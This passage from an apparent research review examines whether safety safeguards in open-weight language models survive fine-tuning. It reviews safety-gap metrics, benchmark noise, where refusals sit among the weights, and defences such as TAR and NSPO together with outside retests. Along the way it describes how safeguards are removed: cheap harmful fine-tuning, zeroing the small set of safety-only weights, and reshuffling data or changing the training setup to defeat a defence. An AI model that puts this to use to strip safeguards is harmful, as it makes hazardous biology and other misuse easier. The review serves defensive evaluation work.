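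A model can also score well because it knew little hazardous material to begin with. The top two places went to small models with no added defence, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, perhaps because they had little hazardous biology to recover. A defence's measured gain can also be smaller than the change caused by a different training setting. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and the undefended comparison 0.316, which Dahlgren and Muhamed count as an improvement, but halving the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

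Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. They multiply the model's accuracy on WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by its compliance rate, the share of openly dangerous questions that it answers. To measure accuracy separately from compliance, they take the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability on each WMDP question, so that even a model inclined to refuse gives an answer. The safety gap is the product after removal minus the product before.

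A chat model that gets 80% of the WMDP questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% without changing its accuracy, the score rises to 0.76, so the gap is 0.72. For a smaller model that gets 55% right, the same change in compliance gives a gap of about 0.50. A model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing, and would score 0.24 at 95% compliance.

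Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. They estimated dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy by compliance, and the gap in this product between the original and altered models widened with size. They note that the product is only a proxy and may overstate the danger.

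### Steps, examples and dollars

Most claims of resistance are stated as the number of training steps or examples a defence withstands, and that number depends heavily on who ran the tests. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps.

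Part of that gap may come from the units. One step processes a batch of examples, so 500 steps with eight examples each amount to 4,000 examples. When Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, a factor of ten or more remains between claims and outside tests. A step count is a poor measure of effort without the batch size and other settings. Dahlgren and Muhamed's runs end at 500 steps, so a safeguard that failed at step 600 would look permanent in their results. *A Few Steps Further* continued the same attack on six defences for three full passes through the data and, according to its title, the protection erodes. Any fixed stopping point is artificial, because whoever is removing the safeguard decides how long to train.

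Even thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such a run may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the remover would have more trouble finding suitable training data. If not, a tenfold increase in steps could raise the cost from $30 to $300, which would discourage a person with little money more than a well-funded group.

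Few developers publish adversarial fine-tuning tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### What "negligible loss" can mean

Papers on defences like to report that the capability loss was negligible. How small a loss a benchmark can detect depends mainly on the number of questions. MMLU-Pro has 12,032, and Hossain and colleagues used 560 of them to save computing time. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is

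√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.021,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way. The 10% limit for such a model is 4.5 points, so the limit and the noise are about the same size.

Testing a model on the same questions before and after it is altered reduces noise, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two scores on the same questions is usually about as noisy as one score alone. By that rule, an observed loss of zero on 560 questions is compatible with a true loss of up to 4 points. An altered model with a true loss of 7 points would score within the 4.5-point limit about 12% of the time, and a search with 40 trials may give it several chances to do so.

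The calculation can also run backwards, from the loss a developer cares about to the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the formula

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²,

where δ is the true loss and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. With N questions, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the loss four times out of five. The value of σ depends on how closely the two models' right and wrong answers agree. A correlation of 0.5 reproduces Wang's rule, and a lightly modified copy of a model may well reach 0.9. For models that score around 45%, the formula gives:

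| True loss | Questions needed, correlation 0.5 | Questions needed, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 780 | about 160 |
| 2 points | about 4,900 | about 970 |
| 1 point | about 19,400 | about 3,900 |

In the middle column, even the full MMLU-Pro has too few questions to detect a 1-point loss reliably. Kotawala found the same problem on a public leaderboard, where MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to resolve four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten. Correcting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the count to six, since two models may differ greatly in law and hardly at all in physics. This correction matters for safety work because a defence aimed at dangerous biology may cause most of its capability loss in a few related subjects.

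Testers can reduce noise without writing new questions by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference between two typical models must reach about 11 points to count as significant if the tester treats their scores as independent. If the tester instead compares the models question by question and averages repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on small samples, error bars from the usual formulas contain the true difference less often than they should. TamperTest used 100 questions per benchmark, and at that size even the usual formula gives a margin of about 10 points for a score of 45%.

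A claim that the loss of capability is "negligible" therefore means little without the number of test questions and the margin of error. A developer also has to say how large a loss would matter. A drop of 2 points may be acceptable in exchange for a lasting safeguard, but the developer should know about it beforehand.

### Losses that one benchmark misses

A larger sample of MMLU-Pro would still test only one kind of ability. Hossain and colleagues checked how well it stands in for others, using 48 combinations of model and tampering. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. They take this as support for using MMLU-Pro alone. But a developer who reports no loss needs evidence that the other abilities hold up whenever MMLU-Pro does, which these percentages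 do not provide. Changes on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, did not track changes on MMLU-Pro. For someone asking about the virus, those skills may matter more than performance on a general exam.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards from Llama 3 models by fine-tuning left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another removal method caused little loss on either measure. The measured loss for the same model could therefore be close to zero or quite large, depending on the method and the benchmark.

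A benchmark can also count a failure to follow the answer format as a loss of capability. In TamperBench, one defended model gave no answer letter on 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions, although the prompt asked for one. Its score rose from 18% to 24% when a judging model accepted answers in words, but the undefended version scored 45%, so the answer format explained only the smaller part of the apparent loss.

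To measure trainability, a tester has to fine-tune the defended model and an undefended copy on the same harmless task, then compare how well and how quickly each one learns. TamperBench trains models on harmless text to see whether safety survives, but it doesn't score how well they learned. Some defence papers measure harmless ability only after further fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues applied their own version of a defence from one such paper to two Llama models and tested them before any further fine-tuning, the models scored about 8% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended models scored around 40%.

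## How far ordinary refusal training overlaps with general ability

In worst-case tests, Hossain and colleagues could make every one of their 21 models largely compliant with little loss of capability. Under the argument about shared computation, this is because ordinary refusal training leaves a separable safeguard. Since 2024 researchers have looked for such a safeguard inside normally trained models, and have found a small set of components that seem to serve only refusals, but also a great deal of overlap between refusals and everything else the models do.

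### Components that seem to serve refusals alone

Wei and colleagues scored each of Llama 2's weights for its importance to a set of refusals, and again for its importance to ordinary instructions, to find the 3% or so that matter only for safety. When they set those weights to zero, the 7-billion-weight model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. The compliance figure may be too high, because they counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as compliant, including nonsense.

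They also removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without first sparing the ones needed to follow ordinary instructions. Accuracy then fell to about 0.35. Many of the weights that refusals rely on most are therefore also needed for other tasks.

Li and Kim (2024) repeated the exercise in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* with neurons and channels, which are larger units than single weights, and sorted them into four groups. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, about 1.3% of units served only safety, 13.3% served only general ability, 14.8% served neither and about 70% served both. Removing the 1.3% raised average compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 66% and lowered average accuracy from 58.3% to 56.9%. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, removing a similar share of units raised compliance from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

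If fine-tuning erodes safety by overwriting these units, holding them fixed should preserve it. Li and Kim reported that a model keeps its safety through fine-tuning when about 7.5% of its units are frozen (the safety-only units and the most important shared ones), but their figures show only partial protection. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the share of Llama 2's responses that GPT-4 rated as highly harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% without freezing and to 7.2% with it. In Llama 3, where they applied the freeze to only the first 12 layers, the share rose from 3% to 23% without it and to 19.4% with it. All the fine-tuning data were harmless, so these tests did not measure whether freezing protects against someone trying to remove the safety.

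Wei and colleagues froze far more of the model's weights but got less protection. Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, Llama 2 complied with 89% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same pattern in newer models. Protecting the layers from which they could restore refusals did not preserve refusals against deliberate fine-tuning. A part of the model where refusals are easy to break is therefore not necessarily one where they are easy to defend.

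### Weights that serve both

A round of training changes a model's weights, and a few main directions account for most of this change, or update. Several proposed defences assume that the main directions of the safety update carry safety and little else, so that a developer can protect them or filter later training through them. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in four ways on five Llama and Qwen models.

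The researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful responses. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main safety directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Any training seems to have a large effect along the safety directions.

The researchers then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, so that they made up 20% of the total, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, unfiltered training raised mathematics accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. A filter that lowered harmfulness to 1.56 also lowered accuracy to 0.75, which removed about three fifths of the increase in harmfulness and about six sevenths of the gain in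 accuracy.

The third test compared the updates with one another. The harmful update overlapped most with the useful one. If safety had its own region, the harmful update should instead have overlapped most with the reverse of the safety update, since both make a model less safe. A final test found that the activations produced by two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those produced by harmless mathematics prompts.

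These tests cover linear subspaces, and mostly the strongest directions in them. They could miss a group of weights as small as those Wei and colleagues found, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests the 2024 approach more directly, by checking whether methods for locating safety find the same region when the harmful prompts change. It covers four published methods, which look for single weights, neurons, whole layers or LoRA weights. The study ran three of them on ten different sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components found every time by the number found at least once, so identical regions would score 1. Most scores lay between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. Scores fell further when the study excluded components that also matter for ordinary requests. For example, the score for the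 neuron method on Llama 2 dropped from 0.62 to 0.16. The study could not reproduce the published results for whole layers.

This measure is strict when comparing ten regions. Suppose each region holds 100 weights, of which 75 are common to all ten and 25 appear in no other region. The score is 75 / (75 + 10 × 25), or 0.23. By the same calculation, a score of 0.28 is compatible with a common core of up to about 80% of each region, and a score of 0.16 with up to about two thirds. The study therefore doesn't rule out a stable core, but a developer who froze the region found with one set of prompts would miss a good part of the region found with another.

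### What ordinary safety training costs

If refusals and abilities share weights, training one should disturb the other. The clearest measurements come from reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. One version paired each harmful question with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and a refusal. The other used long chains of reasoning about safety. The team measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

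| State of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's test scores by 31 points, an alignment tax that left it worse at the tests than before it learned to reason. Training on the long examples lowered scores by 7 points and halved the harmful answers. Reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, more than tripling the share of harmful answers.

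It is hard to tell how much of the capability loss comes from overlap and how much from the training recipe. A model trained on 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning may simply learn to reason briefly. The long examples lowered the science score by only 1 point on a second reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written those examples, so they resembled what the Qwen model already produced. But the safety gain was also smaller, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

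Others have since tried to reduce this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two approaches, writing better safety examples and, during safety training, freezing the weights most critical to reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model with checks that a program can verify. It also defines the tax as zero whenever reasoning improves, whereas C₀ − C₁ would be negative.

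### Confining safety updates to spare directions

Two recent methods take the overlap as given and look for room around it. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain each safety update so that a layer's response to ordinary text stays the same. Their method, NSPO, works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 general examples (common sense, mathematics and code) through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. Call the matrix of these inputs K.
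2. Find the directions that these inputs hardly use. Mathematically, they are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero.
3. During safety training, delete from each update Δ everything except the part along those unused directions.

If W is the layer's weight matrix and ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on ordinary text does not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary inputs all point along (1, 0) and safety training would change one row of weights by (0.3, 0.4). The projection reduces this change to (0, 0.4), so ordinary inputs still give the same output. A harmful request that produces the input (0.6, 0.8) now changes the output by 0.32, compared with 0.50 without the projection. The method therefore loses some of the safety effect of each training step, and it would achieve nothing if harmful requests produced exactly the same inputs as harmless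 ones.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with several other methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), a common technique that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The scores below are percentages, and the DPO column shows results for the version trained only on safety preferences.

| Test | Llama 3 8B before | DPO | NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B before | DPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
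| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.6 | 22.9 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Olympiad problems | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 39.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| Instruction-following (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 94.3 |

Niu and colleagues describe most losses as within 1%, with a few of up to 2.67%. In their table, no loss in mathematics or programming exceeds 0.7 points, and the largest loss is 2.9 points, on instruction-following in Llama 3. Several scores rose slightly. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen.

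There is limited room to add safety without losing ability, however. Building K from more general examples preserved more of the model's ability but made it less safe, because more examples leave fewer unused directions. The starting models had already been through their developers' safety training, so these figures measure only the ability lost by adding further safety, not the total lost to safety training.

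Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply a similar idea to gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights alters the training loss fastest. They compute gradients for a few general abilities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, on 100 to 200 examples each. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these gradients, and g is the safety gradient, the model learns from

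g − U(Uᵀg),

which is the safety gradient with its overlap removed. For a small enough step, this leaves the chosen abilities unchanged. The guarantee covers neither large steps nor abilities that nobody included.

In practice some loss remained. After two rounds of ordinary safety training, a Llama 3.1 model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 67.3 to 43.3, compared with 57.7 when the projection was used. For Qwen2.5, the projection nearly eliminated the loss on that test (64.3 before training, 64.0 after), but the MMLU score was 1.5 points lower than with ordinary safety training. The projection also made the models slightly less safe than ordinary training did. On StrongREJECT, which Sun and colleagues score so that 100 is safest, the Llama model scored 94.5 with the projection and 99.9 without it. The projection also lengthened a single round of supervised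 fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

Overlap therefore reduces capability a lot when safety training ignores it, and only a little when the training works around it. But Young's geometry predicts that if safety is placed in directions that ordinary abilities don't use, someone can remove it without affecting those abilities. Both papers test safety mainly with harmful prompts, which don't show how well it would survive attempts to remove it.

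### Shared location and functional dependence

Refusals and general abilities share some weights, yet removing refusals does little damage to those abilities. This is possible because two behaviors can share weights without one depending on the other. Some of the same weights may take part in both refusing requests and answering biology questions, for example, but the biology ability depends functionally on refusals only if it stops working when they do. Removing refusals reduces an ability only if the ability depends on them in this way.

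In ordinary models, refusal seems to depend on general ability, but not the other way around. Refusing a question about a virus requires understanding the question, but answering it does not require the ability to refuse. Li and Kim report that disabling about 1.3% of the units is enough to stop most refusals, so the other 70% can be shared with general ability without making refusal harder to remove. This may also be why methods for locating safety disagree. If refusing takes several steps in sequence, breaking any one stops it, and different prompts may lead researchers to different steps.

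The third step of the argument therefore needs to be stricter. A safeguard is inseparable only if every part it needs is also needed by the abilities the remover wants to keep. Even this may not be enough, because fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than deleting them. NSPO changes the same matrices that the model uses for mathematics and programming, yet the model's scores in both hardly change. A remover can hope to take out a safeguard with equally little effect on those scores.

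### Safety as a small, late change

One-way dependence explains why safety training can be easy to remove, but not why it is often removed by accident. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so they treat training as compressing several datasets at once with limited capacity. Pretraining data vastly outnumber safety data, so the best use of that capacity favours the pretraining data.

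They then ask what happens when someone adds a small third dataset. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end and pulled, where the weaker spring stretches more. In symbols, the product

|Dᵢ| × ΔDᵢ

is about the same for every dataset, where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔDᵢ is how far the model's behaviour has moved away from it. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a little further training disturbs the safety behaviour about 1,000 times as much.

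In experiments on models of several types and sizes, behaviour learned in alignment training declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the model neared its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data. Models with more alignment training also returned to their pretraining behaviour faster, which suggests that adding ordinary refusal training doesn't make safety harder to remove.

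The theory treats all the data as if the model learned them together, but Rosati and colleagues showed that the order of training affects how fast a model relearns something. The theory also doesn't explain why fine-tuning removes refusals but leaves the model able to follow instructions, since both behaviours come from a comparatively small amount of late training. The likely reason is that most fine-tuning data consist of instructions the model should carry out, which reinforces instruction-following and never exercises refusal.

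### Curvature

Elasticity is an account based on amounts of data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers one based on directions in weight space, and starts from a different puzzle. Harmless fine-tuning regularly damages safety, yet if safety is sensitive to only a few directions among billions, such training should almost never change the weights along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of a billion weights, a random update would have about a millionth of its squared length along them.

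Their explanation is that training does not travel in a straight line. An invented example with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Suppose the loss on a harmless task is −x − cxy, where c is a constant, and a change in y harms safety by ½λy², where λ measures how sensitive safety is. Training starts at x = y = 0. There, changing y does nothing for the task, so the first step moves only x and safety looks untouched. Once x has grown, raising y helps the task as well. After a short training time t, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the harm to safety is

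λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. If the first step had already pointed partly along y, the harm would have grown with the square of the time, so doubling the time would have multiplied it by 4.

Springer and colleagues prove the general version for early training. They show that the harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if safety is concentrated in a few sharply sensitive directions, the first updates nearly avoid those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path towards them. They conclude that a defence gives false reassurance if it only steers the first updates away from sensitive directions.

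Their experiments support parts of this. In two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, they confirmed that a few directions dominate the sensitivity. They also scored how far fine-tuning on seven datasets had moved the weights along those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher, with one exception, for the datasets that damaged safety, including some that looked harmless. With LoRA the relationship was unclear. The score measures where the weights ended up, so it doesn't test the predicted growth over time. Springer and colleagues consider the curvature term too computationally demanding to calculate for now.

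Results from the projection methods are mixed on whether sensitive directions shift during training. Sun and colleagues recomputed their general-ability directions every few steps. Without this recomputation, the projection no longer protected the model's accuracy on short factual questions, as would be expected if the directions shifted. But Niu and colleagues computed theirs once, before training, and still saw only small losses in ability.

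Curvature matters most for accidental damage to refusals. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples pushes it directly along the sensitive directions from the first step, and Springer and colleagues treat this as the simple case that needs no further geometric analysis. To make refusals survive such fine-tuning, a developer has to change how the model responds to it.

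## Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

One way to make a model's safety training withstand later fine-tuning is to simulate the attack during that training. The developer fine-tunes copies of the model on harmful material, checks how much of the safety training is undone, and adjusts the original weights so that less is undone next time. Peter Henderson and others tried this in 2023 on a small BERT-style model, a type that fills in missing text. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chat models with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At least two outside teams have since retested TAR.

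### How TAR works

TAR assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for, say, 500 steps, but who cannot spend a large fraction of the compute that pretraining took. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to suppress hazardous knowledge. For biology, the method runs as follows:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard. The developer assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors, while training it as usual on harmless text. This alone lowers accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.
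2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The data and settings vary from one rehearsal to the next.
3. At several points along those 64 steps, test the copy on hazardous text that the rehearsed attack did not use.
4. Calculate which change in the weights would have made the copy do worse on that text. Apply it to the original weights, along with a change that protects harmless behaviour.
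5. Discard the copy and start again from step 2, 750 times in all.

That comes to about 48,000 simulated training steps. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight large GPUs for a model with 8 billion weights, and they list the amount of computing required as an obstacle to protecting larger models.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

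Here attack(θ) is the weights after a rehearsed attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain, which protects harmless behaviour, is the usual loss for predicting harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the safeguarded model from step 1. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

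Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of a 64-step attack takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the slope measured after the attack directly to the weights from before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack moves one weight from 2 to 5. At 5, L_TR has a slope of 0.4, so a lower weight would be safer. At 2, L_retain has a slope of −0.6, so a higher weight would be better for harmless text. With λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, the combined slope is 4 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the weight from 2 to 1.9. With λ_TR = 1, the combined slope is −0.2, and the same step size raises the weight to 2.02.

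The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, as Henderson's method had, the model learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Rewarding high entropy on hazardous text instead kept the loss high throughout the rehearsed attacks. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model with maximum entropy treats all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary as equally likely, which gives a loss of about 11.8. In one 1,000-step test attack, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 1 in 1,100.

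For refusals, L_TR is the loss from direct preference optimization. It is low when, after the rehearsed attack, the model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

### The results that TAR's developers reported

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two models in 24, and each attack used 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Other subjects" are the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard, tested before any attack. RMU is the unlearning method from the WMDP paper.

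| Hazard | Hazardous questions, undefended | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU lowered accuracy on other subjects by at most 1.5 points, but the attacks undid nearly all of its effect. TAR held up far better but lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The 12.6-point loss in the biology case is about 30% of the model's margin over random guessing. The TAR paper's abstract describes the method as "preserving benign capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with these figures, though the body of the paper describes a trade-off.

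The refusal version lost ability for a smaller gain in tamper resistance. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of HarmBench's jailbreak prompts and the TAR model with 63.9%. The TAR model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, which Tamirisa and colleagues consider acceptable because some fairly capable open models score lower. Before any tampering, though, the TAR model complied with 31.4% of the jailbreak prompts and the ordinary model with only 14.7%, so users who never alter the model would get one that is less able and easier to jailbreak.

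Rehearsal also protects best against the attacks that the developer thought to rehearse. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one kind of attack out of the biology training, that attack restored accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included it. A software error similarly affected the first version of their results by making the test attacks shuffle their data in orders that the rehearsals had already used. After they corrected it, resistance lasted for 500 steps in nearly all attacks but varied from run to run at 1,000.

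Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether the model could still learn from harmless data. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left its accuracy on hazardous questions near 30%. However, when the defence withstood an attack, the model's general accuracy was low too. They warn that harmless users could get the same poor result if their data include some of the restricted material. This might happen to a hospital that fine-tunes the model on records from its infectious disease ward.

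### What outside testers found

The best-known retest, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), examined TAR's biology model and representation noising, an earlier defence that Domenic Rosati and others published in 2024. Representation noising trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise in every layer, which is supposed to leave fine-tuning nothing to build on. In the original tests, a Llama 2 model with this defence still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

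Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the data. The results varied widely, though the published ones fell within the range they observed. The worst runs matter because an attacker needs only one that succeeds. In two of the three settings they tried for representation noising, the worst run was about as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. For TAR, the worst run of each of three attacks raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions above 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model.

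The attacks succeeded more consistently with different training software. When the testers changed the prompt format, the first public TAR model answered more than 45% of the hazardous questions correctly without any fine-tuning. Its developers traced this to biology text accidentally included in the harmless training data, and their corrected model no longer had the weakness.

Even the corrected model apparently still had the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on text with no hazardous content, which could not have taught it the answers, largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Representation noising failed in the same way after training on only 100 harmless examples.

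Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR resists some attacks only because the first steps of fine-tuning become unstable. The weights make very large jumps, which wreck the model before it can relearn anything. This obstacle depends on how the attacker trains.

TAR's developers first reported an average over 28 attacks, which hid some of these weaknesses. Twenty of the attacks were variations on one procedure, and only 2 used a common kind of fine-tuning that defeated TAR in both the developers' own tests and the retest. Qi and colleagues would prefer developers to make narrower claims. They give the example of a rating for safes, based on an Underwriters Laboratories standard, which certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

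The retest also covered more abilities than the original test. The scores below compare the undefended model with the corrected TAR biology model. All are percentages except the MT-Bench scores.

| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
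| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR model lost about 11 points on MMLU and almost all of its score on school mathematics. On MMLU the tester only checks which of four letters the model gives the highest probability, but a mathematics problem requires several coherent sentences, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. It gave garbled replies even to questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats on each model and kept the better score, so other users may see larger losses.

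The 2026 TamperBench results are consistent with this. Hossain and colleagues tested the developers' released TAR model, which scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Its worst-case harmfulness on StrongREJECT was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Some of that small reduction may come from the model giving worse answers rather than resisting tampering. The attackers also had little capability to preserve, since the 10% limit on capability losses was measured from TAR's score of 0.18.

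### Other defences of the same kind

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, including TAR, on two versions of Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Several of the defences train the model against simulated tampering. Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalizes the model according to how much it would learn from it. T-Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to give safe answers anyway. CTRL works on the training data instead, and CRL trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests far apart.

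T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced capability the most. On the Llama models, they cut MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, no better than guessing among ten answers. Average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still 0.70 or more. With Booster and CRL, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

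CRL's own developers had also released a defended Llama model, which kept its full MMLU-Pro score of 0.45. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, against 0.35 without the defence. After malicious fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without the defence. So CRL may slightly reduce accidental damage to safeguards without measurable loss of capability, but it does not hinder someone who wants to remove them.

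Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tested them against an attack limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and searched for the defence settings that worked best against it. Tuning Booster this way cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. With a version of TAR, harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of these models withstood the full-strength attack. Booster might still be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and screens their data, since a few harmful examples could slip through. It offers little protection for open weights, because nothing limits attackers to 2% harmful data.

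### Gradient sealing

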